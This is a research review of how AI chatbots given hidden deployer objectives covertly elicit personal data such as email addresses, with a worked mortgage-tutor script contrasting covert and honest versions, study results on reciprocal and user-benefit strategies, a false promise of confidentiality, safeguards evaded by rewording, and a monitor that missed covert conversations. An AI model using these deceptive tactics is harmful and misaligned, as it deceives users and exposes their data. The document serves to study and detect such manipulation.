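# How AI Assistants Can Obtain Personal Data Without Asking Directly, and How This Might Be Detected

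## What covert elicitation is and who can set it up

People tell AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a good deal about their health, work and families while asking questions or getting help with writing. Covert elicitation is steering such a conversation so that the user gives personal data, such as an email address, an employer's name or a medical condition, without being told that obtaining it is a goal. The chatbot may still do everything the user asks, and often has to, because its help keeps the user talking.

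The term "elicitation" comes from intelligence work. DCSA's *Elicitation* (2021), a leaflet from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency for staff with access to classified information, defines it as a structured way of getting predetermined information from people "without making them aware that they are a collection target". The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* defines it more briefly as collecting information without raising suspicion that anyone is after specific facts. In both definitions, the target is unaware of the collector's purpose. A user who types an address into a chat knows they have shared it, but doesn't know that someone wanted it before the conversation began.

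### Where the boundaries run

A shop's chatbot makes an open request when it asks for a phone number and explains that the courier will call on arrival. Open requests can work very well. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 600 video-game players on two new game trailers. Half filled in an ordinary online form, and half answered a chatbot that asked open-ended questions and followed up. The chatbot drew more specific and informative answers, and the players knew throughout that they were taking a survey.

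An open request for personal data becomes covert when the stated reason leaves out the main one. For example, a chatbot may ask for an email address to send a guide, and the offer may be genuine, but the deployer (the person or company that configures the chatbot and offers it to users) may have designed the exchange to build a mailing list. This definition does not depend on data-protection law, which has its own rules on undisclosed purposes.

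People also disclose personal data that nobody sought, for example when they paste in a CV to have the grammar corrected. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) looked for such disclosures in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. In the samples analysed, a commercial detector flagged personally identifiable information in over 70% of queries, and almost 15% of queries touched on sensitive topics that such detectors are not built to find, like sexual preferences or drug use. Personal details also appeared where few people would expect them, in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests.

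Names of people and organisations made up most of the 70% figure, and some of those names belonged to characters in stories. Email and postal addresses were among the rarest items, but WildChat's curators had already run a removal tool that catches well-formatted identifiers most easily. If this pattern holds more widely, users volunteer plenty of context but comparatively few contact details, so anyone collecting contact details would have a reason to elicit them. *Hoovered up as a data point*, a survey of 211 regular chatbot users in the UK by Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, found that most were reluctant to share sensitive information, but many struggled to withhold details that the chatbot needed to give a useful answer. Only 7% had opted out of having their chats used for training.

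A reader can infer personal facts that someone never states. For example, if someone asks which tram reaches a certain hospital in time for the night shift, a reader can guess their city and occupation. The distinction between inference and elicitation becomes less clear when a chatbot chooses its questions to make such guesses easier.

Finally, tracking happens outside the conversation. For example, a user asks for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood, and the site bases the chat's title on the question. A script from an advertising company then copies that title from the page, without affecting the chatbot's replies.

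### How a chatbot comes to have two goals

Most companies that offer a chatbot use a model built by someone else. They rent access to one from a firm such as OpenAI, or download one whose files are public, and configure it with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that users normally do not see. A travel agency might use one to instruct the model to answer only questions about holidays and never to quote a price without tax. The model bases each reply on both the system prompt and the conversation so far.

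A system prompt can give a model more than one goal. For example, it can tell the model to help plan holidays and also to obtain the user's phone number without revealing the attempt. A hidden objective is a goal that the chatbot pursues alongside the user's task and conceals from the user. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) gave a chatbot the open goal of providing ordinary help and the hidden objective of obtaining the user's email address.

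OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. (OpenAI calls the deployer a "developer" and reserves the word "system" for its own messages.) OpenAI acknowledges that users may be unaware of the developer's messages and that the two parties' goals may differ. Deployers must stay within OpenAI's rules, but users have the least authority and know the least about the instructions the model has been given. A user can infer little from a hidden system prompt, because deployers routinely hide them and most contain only harmless instructions, such as a brand's preferred tone of voice.

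Setting up a hidden objective takes little skill. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to make a malicious chatbot. One is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, and it requires labelled data, computing power and access to the model itself. The other is writing a system prompt, which only requires typing instructions into a text box. The researchers built their own data-collecting chatbots with system prompts alone, on three models that anyone can download. They wanted models that an attacker could run without special servers, and two of the three took up less than 20 gigabytes each. All three refused a plain instruction to ask users for personal information, but different wording got around this safeguard.

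An attacker doesn't need to run a model, because several platforms let members of the public publish a chatbot by writing only a system prompt. OpenAI's GPT Store has more than three million of these chatbots, according to Zhan and colleagues. *Power of Words* (2025) describes an adversary who uses Coze, another such platform, to obtain one chosen kind of data rather than whatever the user happens to reveal. This targeted elicitation is harder to achieve, partly because people who sense a risk sometimes give false details.

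A deployer that runs the assistant on its own website can get the data from the conversation log. On a platform that doesn't share its logs, the deployer needs another way to collect it, such as an add-on that sends what the user typed to an outside server. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) cites audits that found that add-ons for OpenAI's custom chatbots gathered data that OpenAI prohibits them from collecting.

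### Other sources of the goal

Covert elicitation may happen without the deployer intending it. A third party can plant text in a web page or document that the chatbot reads during a task, and the model may treat that text as an instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists this risk alongside the more general risk of misalignment, in which training leaves a model pursuing an objective its makers did not intend.

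Training could produce a data-collecting chatbot deliberately, if someone fine-tunes a model on conversations that end with the user giving their phone number. It could also do so by accident, if the training rewards something that tends to accompany disclosure, such as long and intimate conversations. A goal that comes from training is much harder to find than one set by a prompt, because there is no prompt stating it for a platform to read. The likelihood of the accidental version is still a matter of reasoning, not evidence. Zhan and colleagues and *Spilling the Beans* both set the goal by prompt, so their results don't show how readily training would create it.

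A commercial chatbot can come to elicit data covertly without anyone intending to deceive users. Suppose a company judges its sales chatbot by how many contact details it collects, tests different wordings, and keeps whichever collects more. If users give an address more readily when they do not see what it is for, the company will tend to keep wordings that obscure the purpose.

Contact details can be collected and sold for profit. In *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem*, Vekaria, Demir and Kollnig (2026) studied the trade in "leads", the details of people who have asked for a quote on something like insurance. They examined over 100 health-related websites that gather such details, monitored 200 phone numbers and email addresses they controlled, and bought leads, including their own, from three major platforms. Sellers passed the data to unvetted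 buyers, often with added or invented attributes such as health status and weight. These sites used web forms, and the findings do not show that chatbots feed the same market, but the operator of a chatbot that collects the same details would have something to sell there. Some companies disclaim this kind of incentive. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, for example, refers to a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. This is one company's statement of intent, and users of chatbots run by anyone else cannot rely on it.

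### Precedents among people and older machines

DCSA's leaflet describes some elicitation techniques that a chatbot might use. An elicitor can make a deliberately false statement so that the target corrects it, or trade confidences by sharing something that sounds private so that the target feels obliged to do the same. Flattery gets people talking about their work. In bracketing, the elicitor suggests a range instead of asking directly for a figure, and the target then narrows it. The agency says these methods work because of ordinary traits, such as the wish to be polite and helpful, the tendency to correct others, and the habit of underestimating the value of information. The leaflet is training material and gives no success rates. It mainly concerns classified work, but SECURE Center (2025) guidance on research security lists personal information among the things elicitors seek.

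Marketers do something similar but milder when they offer a free guide in exchange for an email address. Visitors can normally see the trade, because the form asks for their address before it releases the file. A chatbot can make the same exchange feel like a favour between acquaintances. *Disclosure decisions* (Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which chatbots first gave users email addresses that were useful to them. Those users were more likely to give their own addresses than users who had received nothing.

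Before language models existed, researchers were already studying how people disclose personal information to computers that disclose something first. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) had people answer personal questions on a computer, and in one condition a remark about the computer preceded each question. The text was fixed and could not adapt to their answers. In an example reproduced by Themistocleous and colleagues, the text gives the computer's top processor speed and adds that most users never need such speeds, so the computer rarely gets used to its full potential. The question that follows is "What has been your biggest disappointment in life?" People disclosed more with these remarks than when they got the questions alone. The order of the questions also mattered, and in a second experiment Moon found that such intimate exchanges could affect how consumers behaved in later interactions.

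Later work supports this effect but finds limits to it. According to *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), studies of conversational systems have found that users disclose more about themselves when a chatbot does the same, though the benefits depend on whether the chatbot's disclosure is relevant and seems appropriate. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* describes the evidence as mixed and cites a case in which even deep, reciprocal disclosure by a chatbot failed to create intimacy. People can also be put off when a machine claims to have feelings.

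Themistocleous and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,276 people each received one of 27 versions of an 18-question questionnaire on matters such as drug use, medical conditions and shopping. People disclosed more when the question came with a statement of why the information was wanted, and more again when the invasive questions came late. So being honest about the purpose does not generally reduce the data a collector gets. It presumably does when users would refuse the real purpose, such as resale, which gives the collector a reason to hide it.

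### What an email address makes possible

The operator of a chatbot that needs no login has the text of the conversation and perhaps a cookie, a small file that marks the user's browser. Neither necessarily reveals the user's name, but an email address usually leads to it, because people keep the same address for years and give it to their bank, their doctor's surgery and the shops they order from. Anyone who has the address can look for the user in any other list that contains it.

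Companies can do this matching without sharing the email address in readable form. A hash function turns the address into a fixed string of characters that is the same on every site. Jazlan and colleagues saw the chatbot service Perplexity send a hashed email address to Singular, an advertising-measurement company, and the chatbot site SeaArt send one to TikTok. Either recipient could link the person's visit to the chatbot with visits to any other site that sends it the same string.

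Anyone who has the address can also contact the person, and that access is hard to revoke. When Vekaria and colleagues tried to opt out of the marketing that followed their test submissions, phone-based opt-outs helped most, but no method stopped the messages completely.

*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of 42 chatbot platforms between 6 and 20 May 2026 to see how often conversations and email addresses already reach the same company. The researchers opened accounts and asked each general-purpose chatbot about the weather in a city and then for a dentist in one of its neighbourhoods. They sent health chatbots a message about anxiety and medication, and asked legal chatbots a question about immigration status. They recorded everything the browser sent out and searched it for the prompts, the conversation titles and the account's email address.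 Twenty-one platforms sent conversation titles to third-party trackers, and nine sent the user's prompts word for word.

| What Bekos and colleagues found | General-purpose platforms (25) | Health, legal and education platforms (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Sent conversation titles to a tracker | 13 | 8 |
| Sent verbatim prompts to a tracker | 4 | 5 |
| Leaked conversation content and also sent the user's email | 11 | 8 |
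| One company received both | 8 | 7 |

On two of the eight general-purpose platforms in the last row, Writesonic and You.com, the email and the conversation were sent in the same request. On four more, they were sent separately but with a shared identifier, so the recipient could join them with certainty. The researchers saw no shared identifier for Kimi and PolyBuzz, so a recipient could make only a probable match, using the IP address or the browser's characteristics. Among the specialised services, the legal assistant AI Lawyer sent the conversation title and the email together to both Meta and ByteDance. Bekos and colleagues measured what left the browser, so their method cannot show whether any recipient joined the records.

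Much of this leakage looks like an accident of page design. Chatbot sites give each conversation its own page, with a title generated from the user's prompt. Analytics and advertising scripts have always copied page titles, which reveal very little on a shoe shop's website but summarize what the user asked on a chatbot site. You.com put the prompt itself in the page's web address, exposing it to any script that reads the address. The fault can be fixed, since ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers concerned after the measurements, and TheLawGPT changed its configuration when the researchers notified it. The figures cover two weeks of measurements from one location in the eastern United States, using free accounts and accepting every consent prompt. Results may be quite different for a user in Europe who refuses cookies.

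Two other teams found the same kind of leak with different methods. Jazlan and colleagues typed a single prompt, "pregnancy test near me", into 20 chatbots. Seventeen shared some information with a third party, and 15 passed on the web address or identifier of the conversation. Three sent readable parts of the conversation, including replies, to Microsoft Clarity, which records what appears on a visitor's screen. The team found no exposure of content or identity to third parties in some chatbots' private modes. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues also tested phone apps in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*. They found that six of nine web versions and three of eight Android apps disclosed conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots to third parties, often with a persistent identifier. Some providers also left whole conversations open to anyone who had the link, including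 trackers.

In the study by Bekos and colleagues, the email address came from the sign-up process, which the user could at least see. Covert elicitation matters most when the deployer can't get the address that way, either because the chatbot requires no account or because the platform doesn't share its users' account details. An email address given during the chat then links the conversation to a person. The address may also be sent to more places than the deployer planned. On the three sites that sent conversation text to Clarity, Clarity collected the user's name and email because they appeared on the page, and it would presumably also collect an address typed into the chat.

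## Offering a useful resource by email

A chatbot with the hidden objective of collecting email addresses can offer to email the user something useful. It first answers the user's questions well. When the user asks about a broad subject, it says the subject deserves further reading and offers to put together a guide, such as a reading list or a summary, and send it by email. It mentions no other way of getting the guide, so a user who accepts needs to provide an address. The address looks like a delivery detail because the user has already made the decision that seemed to matter, which was whether they wanted the guide.

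The chatbot also ends most of its replies with a question or a choice of what to cover next. Human tutors and many harmless chatbots do the same, so the habit isn't a sign of bad intent, but it lets the chatbot steer the conversation. A user who keeps accepting its suggestions will soon reach a topic broad enough to justify a guide, and the offer to email one seems less abrupt after several useful exchanges than it would have at the start. Once the chatbot has the email address, it returns to the lesson with another follow-up question.

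If anything reveals that the offer is a way to collect email addresses, it is that the guide is usually just text, which the chatbot could display in the chat. Email is sometimes more useful, for example if the user wants to print the guide at work or the deployer has made a long PDF with diagrams. Users can ask for the guide in the chat, but the response is weak evidence either way. An honest chatbot may refuse because of a length limit, and one that is collecting addresses may comply and ask for an address again later.

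### One conversation in two versions

Suppose a woman who hopes to buy her first flat uses a free AI tutor, without logging in, to learn how mortgages work. The company behind the tutor sells contact details to mortgage brokers. In the covert version, the company has instructed the tutor to get her email address without revealing why. In the honest version, the company still wants her email address but has instructed the tutor to be open about it. Each turn is one message from her and one reply from the tutor.

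| Turn | Covert version | What the step does | Honest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She asks why early mortgage payments are mostly interest. The tutor explains that on a £200,000 loan at 5% over 25 years, about £833 of the first £1,169 payment is interest. It asks if she would like to compare fixed and variable rates. | The answer is correct and gives her a reason to trust the next one. The closing question sets the next topic. | The tutor gives the same answer and asks the same question. |
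| 2 | She says yes, and mentions that she hopes to buy in the spring. The tutor compares the two kinds of rate, then asks if she wants to know how to choose a mortgage overall. | The closing question moves her from a narrow topic to a broad one. | The tutor makes the same comparison and asks what she would like to know next. |
| 3 | She says yes. The tutor gives four brief points, says the subject deserves proper reading, and offers to prepare a first-time buyer's guide. It has not mentioned email. | The brief answer leaves room for the guide. Accepting has cost her nothing so far. | She asks how to choose a mortgage. The tutor answers in full and offers to set out a guide in the chat. |
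| 4 | She accepts. The tutor describes what the guide will contain and says it can email it straight away. | Email comes up as part of something she has already agreed to. If she wants the guide another way, she has to suggest it herself. | She accepts. The tutor shows the whole guide in the chat. |
| 5 | She says that would be great. The tutor asks where to send it. | This is a direct request for personal data, but it sounds like a question about delivery. | She thanks it. The tutor says it can also email a copy, and that the company would pass her address to mortgage brokers only if she agreed to that separately. |
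| 6 | She types her address. The tutor sends the guide, asks if it has arrived, and offers to explain early repayment charges. | The guide is real, so she has no cause for complaint. Her reply will show whether the address works. | She declines. The tutor offers to explain early repayment charges. |
| 7 | She says the guide has arrived and asks about the charges. The tutor answers well and does not mention email again. | The company has a working address for someone who plans to buy a home in the spring. | She asks about the charges. The tutor answers just as well, and the company has no address. |

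The covert tutor tells her nothing false, but it leaves out the company's plan for her address, which is what makes this covert elicitation. It also leaves out that she could have read the guide without giving an address, which makes it harder for her to refuse. If a company instead withheld the guide from anyone who didn't give an address, and announced that it would sell the address to brokers, its terms would be harsh but it would be open about them.

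The address is worth more to the company because she also volunteered that she plans to buy in the spring, so a broker knows when to contact her.

### The email task in *Spilling the Beans*

*Spilling the Beans* is mainly about getting models to admit hidden objectives, but it includes a test of this tactic. The researchers set up GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to tutor a user on a new topic. Its hidden objective was to get the user's email address without asking for it directly, and to confirm that the address worked by sending something to it. The researchers gave it a tool for sending email and told it to keep the objective confidential. Another instance of GPT-4.1 played the user. Each conversation ended when the simulated user chose to stop or after 35 turns. The researchers generated 20 conversations with the hidden objective and 20 in which the tutor only had to teach.

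The tutor's instructions outlined the offer of an emailed resource and advised against mentioning any alternative to email. They also told the tutor to send whatever it had promised and then make no further offers, so that the user would not become suspicious. If the user agreed to an email but gave no address, the tutor could ask for one, so the ban on direct requests still allowed a question like the one at turn 5 of the mortgage example. The experiment measured how well a model carries out a deployer's plan. It did not test whether a model given only the goal would come up with the same plan.

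The tutor obtained an email address in 9 of 20 conversations (45%), the lowest success rate among the study's four tasks. Assistants with other hidden objectives steered flight bookings towards American Airlines in 65% of attempts and shared a person's location with an outsider in every attempt. In the fourth task, the same kind of tutor had to work a suspicious link into the lesson, and it always succeeded. This task is the most useful comparison because the setting was nearly identical. The tutor could post a link on its own, but it could get an address only if the user chose to type one. In more than half of the conversations, the simulated user did not, even though the tutor had a prepared plan and plenty of time.

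Twenty conversations are too few for a precise estimate. A result of 9 out of 20 (45%) is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 66%, using the usual 95% margin of error. After self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model to admit its errors, the tutor obtained an address in 85% of conversations. The researchers report no significant difference in success before and after this training, and the two margins of error just overlap. If both versions were equally good at the task, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur by chance in about 2% of experiments. Since this was also the widest of four such gaps, it is weak evidence that the training made the tutor better at collecting addresses. It does show how much the 45% might change if the experiment were repeated.

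The scoring was lenient in that it counted a conversation as a success if the user's address appeared anywhere in it, even though the tutor's stated goal included confirming that the address worked. A deployer that wants to contact people can't use an address with a typing error.

The simulated user is a more serious limitation. GPT-4.1 has no inbox that could fill with unwanted email, so it may accept an emailed guide more readily than a person would. It could also be more cautious than a person, since developers train models to handle personal data carefully. The study gives no way to tell which. HiddenAgenda, the earlier set of tests from which the researchers adapted the task, did use human participants, but its tutor tried to get the email address of a research paper's lead author. People may share a stranger's published address far more readily than their own.

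The study also lacks a comparison with an honest tutor. Some users would presumably give an address to a tutor that explained exactly why it wanted one, and others might give one just because a tutor asked. Without those rates, nobody can say how much of the 45% is due to the concealment, or even to the guide. The experiment does show that a model widely available in 2025 could follow such a plan through a long conversation and sometimes succeed. It also shows that a transcript monitor, another model that read the finished conversations, flagged none of them.

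*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) comes closer to testing real people. It recruited 1,035 people across the United States to talk with assistants, some of which had one of five kinds of hidden incentive that served the system's owner, including data extraction. The study measured how far the conversations changed people's beliefs, not whether they gave away an email address. Of the participants, 72% used AI frequently or daily. They tended to trust AI for information but were more sceptical about sharing personal information with it. If that scepticism extends to email addresses, real users may be harder to persuade than the simulated one. But people's stated attitudes to privacy are a poor guide to what they do when someone offers them something useful.

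### Evidence from open offers

Marketers call a guide offered in return for an email address a "lead magnet". Salesforce, which sells marketing software, compares it to a free sample in a grocery store, though shoppers can usually take a sample without giving their contact details.

In *What's the best lead magnet for your business?* (2026), the email-marketing company MailerLite analysed more than 41,000 sign-up forms and pop-ups that over 10,000 of its paying customers had created. On average, 22.2% of the people who opened a form submitted it. The rate was 27.4% for learning resources such as courses and workshops, which are closest to what an AI tutor would offer, 24.6% for reports and ebooks, and 17.5% for forms that offered only a newsletter or updates.

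Forms that offer something to learn from have a sign-up rate more than 50% higher than newsletter forms, but the offer itself may not explain the difference, because nobody assigned visitors to offers at random. Businesses put newsletter forms all over their websites, where they get over ten times as many views as the next most common offer, while a workshop form often sits on a page that people visit because they are already interested in the workshop. MailerLite found that forms with under 100 views converted at more than five times the rate of forms with over 5,000, a far bigger gap than any between types of offer. The sample also leaves out customers whose forms had drawn fewer than 100 sign-ups, so it provides little evidence about offers that failed.

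The results for discounts suggest that relevance matters more than generosity. Discounts are worth money, yet they had the lowest conversion rate of the offers, at 16.2%. MailerLite attributes this to shops showing them to every visitor regardless of interest. Pop-ups, which interrupt the visitor, converted 9% of the time, against 24.4% for forms that are part of a page. A chatbot has an advantage on both counts, because the user has just told it what they want to learn, and it can make the offer within an answer without interrupting anything. This is an inference from web forms, and the percentages don't carry over, because visitors to a sign-up page expect to be asked for their address, while someone asking a tutor about mortgages does not.

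Even among visitors who opened a form for a learning resource, nearly three-quarters left without giving an email address. People often decline a useful offer when they can see that they must give their address to get it.

### What research on commitment and reciprocity supports

The assistant asks for agreement in stages. The user first agrees that a guide would be useful, then agrees to receive it by email, and then types their address. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, after the finding that people who grant a small request become more likely to grant a larger one.

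Ilany-Tzur and Fink (2020) tested two ways of asking for personal data gradually with Rewire, a company that provided international money transfers. When people signed up, Rewire asked for their country, full name, phone number and email address. The researchers varied whether the less intrusive items came first and whether the requests appeared on one page or several. The experiment included 2,504 users, according to Ben-Gurion University's announcement of the results. Asking for the less intrusive items first raised sign-ups by 35%, and spreading the requests over several pages raised them by 55%.

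This is good evidence that breaking a request into steps works, because people were giving real details to a real business. Commitment may not explain the whole effect, though. A page with one question also looks like less work than a page with four, and some people may have carried on for that reason alone. The same is true of chat, where users see only one question at a time. Everyone in the experiment also knew that a financial company was asking for their details to open an account, so the results don't show what happens when a company hides its purpose.

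The conversational format alone seems to increase disclosure. In Adam and Klumpe (2019), users were significantly more likely to disclose information when a platform requested it in a conversation than when it made the same kind of request in static form. They also disclosed more when the platform first told them something about itself, and this effect was stronger in the conversational version. There is less direct evidence that follow-up questions help. The survey chatbot that Xiao and colleagues tested asked follow-up questions and got better answers than a form, but it also differed from the form in several other ways.

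Reciprocity, the feeling that one ought to return a favour, applies to the tutor's early answers, which it gives before asking for anything. The guide is a trade, because the user has to supply an email address first, so research on gifts applies only to the answers. *Trick with treat* (Happ, Melzer and Steffgen, 2016) found that a gift of chocolate made people more willing to reveal a password. The security company Sophos pointed out that about 30% of the people who received chocolate only after the question also gave a password, so much of the compliance had nothing to do with returning a favour. It also pointed out that nobody knows how many of the passwords were real. A tutor that collects addresses cannot tell whether they are real either until an email arrives, which explains why it would ask the user to check their inbox.

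Offering a resource only by email relies on people's tendency to avoid small amounts of effort, which is simpler than either principle. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) studied thousands of MIT students choosing a digital wallet. The researchers put the featured wallets in random order, so some students had to make slightly more effort to reach the one that matched their stated views on privacy. This tangibly affected which wallet they chose, and their choices often contradicted those views. Small incentives also sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. A user who would rather not give the mortgage tutor her email address faces a similar effort. She has to interrupt a pleasant exchange to ask for the guide in another form, while typing the address takes a few seconds.

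*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) uses an online field experiment to argue that choices like trading an email address for a guide come from deep uncertainty about the risk, rather than a lack of concern for privacy. The mortgage example fits this account. The tutor describes the guide in detail, and the user can have it within a minute. But the risk depends on who will receive her address and what they will do with it, and she knows neither. Her agreement shows that she wanted the guide, not that she would have accepted calls from mortgage brokers to get it.

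## Giving help or sympathy before asking

The mortgage tutor disguises its request for an address as a question about delivery. A chatbot can also ask for personal details openly, after helping or sympathising with the user. With the user-benefit strategy, it answers the user's request and then asks for personal data. With the reciprocal strategy, it also offers empathy, reassurance and relatable stories to encourage the user to share personal details in return. Zhan and colleagues tested both strategies in a randomised trial of 502 people.

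### What the user sees, and why it might work

Suppose the woman buying her first flat asks whether she should overpay her mortgage. A user-benefit chatbot explains how overpaying shortens the loan, then asks how old she is and what she does for a living. It ends every useful answer with a personal question.

A reciprocal chatbot pays more attention to the buyer's feelings. If she mentions that a bank turned her down last year, it says that a refusal is upsetting and nothing to be ashamed of. It tells a short story about another buyer who was also refused and assures her that the conversation is confidential. Then it answers her question and asks why the bank turned her down. If the deployer collects what she says, the promise of confidentiality is a lie, whereas the mortgage tutor told her nothing false.

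The user-benefit strategy draws on research showing that people trade privacy for things they find useful. The chatbot helps first and then asks a personal question, so the user could take the answer and ignore the question. But ignoring a question feels rude, and she may expect the next answer to be better if the chatbot knows more about her. She will often be right. Good mortgage advice, for example, requires knowing the borrower's income. Because personal details often do improve the answer, it is hard to tell which questions the chatbot needs to ask.

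*Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025), a paper on AI emotional support, describes two theories that could explain the reciprocal strategy. In social penetration theory, disclosure is mutual and deepens as trust builds over repeated meetings. In social exchange theory, people weigh the rewards of disclosure, such as relief or practical advice, against the risks, such as embarrassment or being thought less of. If the second theory is right, sympathy adds to the rewards, and promises of confidentiality make the risks seem smaller. *Tailored to you* (2026) suggests that an agreeable, validating chatbot can act as an "opener", psychologists' term for someone whose attentiveness gets others to confide in them.

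In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and some had shared details about grief and trauma. Most did nothing to protect their privacy. One participant felt manipulated when a chatbot acknowledged their frustration without fixing the problem, which suggests that sympathy works better when it comes with help.

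Experiments with robots give weaker support. In *A Robot That Listens* (2025), people noticed when a robot listened more actively, but the main tests found no significant difference in how much they disclosed. A further analysis found slight upward trends in disclosure of facts and feelings. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a robot that disclosed more about itself had the opposite effect to the one the researchers expected from earlier studies. They suspect that people did not see its remarks about past conversations with others as genuine sharing, and one participant felt it was "trying to trick me into talking". People might object to a reciprocal chatbot's stories about other people for the same reason.

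### How the trial worked

Zhan and colleagues made 12 chatbots by combining four sets of instructions with three models. Besides the user-benefit and reciprocal instructions, they used a direct set, which instructed the chatbot to ask openly for personal information in every exchange, and a benign set, which contained only the default instructions. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, where the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The models' safeguards did not stop them from following the instructions to seek personal information.

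The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Of the 600 who finished, the researchers excluded 60 for failing an attention check, 30 for barely using the chatbot and 8 for giving the same response throughout the questionnaire. This left 40 to 45 people for each chatbot. They were 19 to 75 years old and had all used AI chatbots before. About four-fifths lived in the UK, elsewhere in Europe or the United States.

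Each participant talked to one randomly chosen chatbot about any subject they liked, then answered questions about trust, privacy and their own honesty. The researchers had told participants only that the study was about their experience of using the chatbot, but afterwards explained its full purpose and let anyone withdraw their data.

The researchers counted disclosures with NuExtract, a language model built to pull structured facts out of ordinary text. It searched each conversation for 103 categories of personal information, and a participant's score was the total number of items found. Its results agreed closely with a researcher's coding of 60 conversations.

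### Which chatbots collected the most

The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most personal data, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbots collected significantly less than either, but significantly more than the benign ones, which collected almost nothing. Every difference except the one between direct and user-benefit had a p-value below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand experiments.

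The researchers had predicted that the user-benefit strategy would collect the most data. One likely reason it didn't is that the direct chatbots often behaved the same way. In 54.1% of their conversations, they met the user's request before asking for data, although they weren't instructed to. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what a chatbot would get by asking without helping.

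The user-benefit chatbots did not always follow their instructions either. When one participant asked for advice on changing jobs, the chatbot asked what was wrong with the current job, then for the participant's name and age, and the participant had to repeat the question. People who disliked the personal questions generally wanted the chatbot to deal fully with their problem first, which is what the user-benefit strategy is supposed to do.

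The reciprocal chatbots' lower total is harder to explain, because all three malicious types asked for personal data about equally often. The difference may come from the kind of question they asked. Direct and user-benefit chatbots tended to ask for several facts at once, such as gender and student status, or to press for a city when someone had given a vaguer location. Reciprocal chatbots asked about the problem the user had raised, which can draw a long and intimate reply with few separate items to count. This explanation fits the example conversations, but the researchers did not test it.

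Much of the gap between the benign chatbots and the rest may come from how often they asked for personal data. The benign chatbots rarely requested it in 84.9% of their conversations. The reciprocal chatbots asked about as often as the direct ones but collected less, which is the opposite of what would be expected if sympathy made people disclose more items. A sympathetic chatbot that never asked for data would show the effect of sympathy alone, but the trial did not include one.

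The largest model, Llama 3 70B, also collected significantly more personal data than the two small ones, Llama 3 8B (p = 0.04) and Mistral 7B (p = 0.0005), which did not differ significantly from each other. The comparison with Llama 3 8B is the better test of size, because Mistral comes from a different company, but the evidence from it is weaker. Participants were also more likely to feel that the 70B model asked for too much, though their other privacy and trust ratings did not differ significantly by model. The 70B model may have collected more because it was more persistent in following its instructions to ask, rather than because it was more persuasive.

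### Discomfort, trust and false answers

The reciprocal chatbots stood out in how people felt about them and how honestly people seem to have answered.

| Chatbot | Personal data collected | Conversations in which users expressed discomfort | Trust | Verified cases of false data (40 in total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | 33.6% | Lower than benign and reciprocal | 16 |
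| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | 19% | Lower than benign | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Less than direct and user-benefit | None reported | No significant difference from benign | 4 |
| Benign | Almost none | No figure given | Baseline | 3 |

Participants called the direct and user-benefit chatbots' questions "confidential", "personal" and "sensitive". One person said a direct chatbot made them feel interrogated. Another had told a user-benefit chatbot about their siblings, including names, addresses and childhood memories, and found it odd when the chatbot suddenly asked for contact details.

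The gap between 33.6% and 19% is one of the few signs that helping first made a difference. With about 125 people per strategy, a gap that wide would occur by chance in roughly 1% of experiments. Help may therefore have made the questions less unpleasant without leading people to give more facts.

Most comments about the reciprocal chatbots were warm. One participant noticed the personal questions but did not mind them because the chatbot asked politely and kindly. A few people found the relatable stories inauthentic or unnecessary, and one asked why the chatbot wanted the information when it was "just an AI", so Zhan and colleagues' claim that nobody reported discomfort is slightly too strong.

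People saw less privacy risk in the reciprocal chatbots than in the direct or user-benefit ones. They rated the reciprocal chatbots' questions about as relevant and justified as those of the benign chatbots, and trusted the two types about equally. The trial was large enough to detect medium-sized differences, so it could have missed a small loss of trust. It also cannot show which part of the reciprocal strategy reassured people, because the chatbots combined empathy, stories, relevant questions and a promise of confidentiality. The promise alone might have lowered the perceived risk.

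Participants more often admitted giving false or incomplete data to the direct and user-benefit chatbots. Some did so openly in the conversation. One gave a first name and said it was fictitious, and another asked to be called Knight. Others were deliberately vague, giving an age range or saying only that they came from a small city.

The researchers checked whether participants were honest about whether they had lied. They compared what participants had told the chatbot with their Prolific records, for 70 who said they had given false data and 70 who said they had not. Of those who admitted lying, the researchers could check 41, and 40 had given false data. Of those who said they had been truthful, they could check 20, and the details matched for 17.

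The second check matters more for the claim that reciprocal chatbots get truthful data, because most of their users said they had told the truth. With only 20 people, the true rate could be from about 64% to 95%. The records also covered only basic facts such as age, gender, country and employment, and someone who gives their real age may still invent a medical history.

The researchers confirmed that 40 people had given false data. Only four of them had talked to a reciprocal chatbot, and three to a benign one. Benign chatbots asked for so little data that their users had few occasions to lie. Reciprocal chatbots asked for data roughly as often as the direct and user-benefit ones, so the low number for them is more informative.

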